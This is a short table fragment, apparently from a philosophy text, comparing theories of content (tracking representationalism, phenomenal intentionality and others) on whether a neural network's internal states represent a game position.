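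| Function from training | They probably represent the position in the game | Learning to predict tokens can give a state a function beyond prediction |
| Psychosemantic interpretation | The verdict depends on which theory of content is correct | The algorithm and the environment together determine a system's attitudes |
| Tracking representationalism | They represent the position but are not experiences | Experience consists in tracking that has a suitable role in the system |
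| Phenomenal intentionality | They have derived content at most | All original content comes from consciousness, and the network is not conscious |
| Qualitative view | They represent the position if they have the right links to it, whether or not the network is conscious | Content depends on contingent links and not on phenomenal character |
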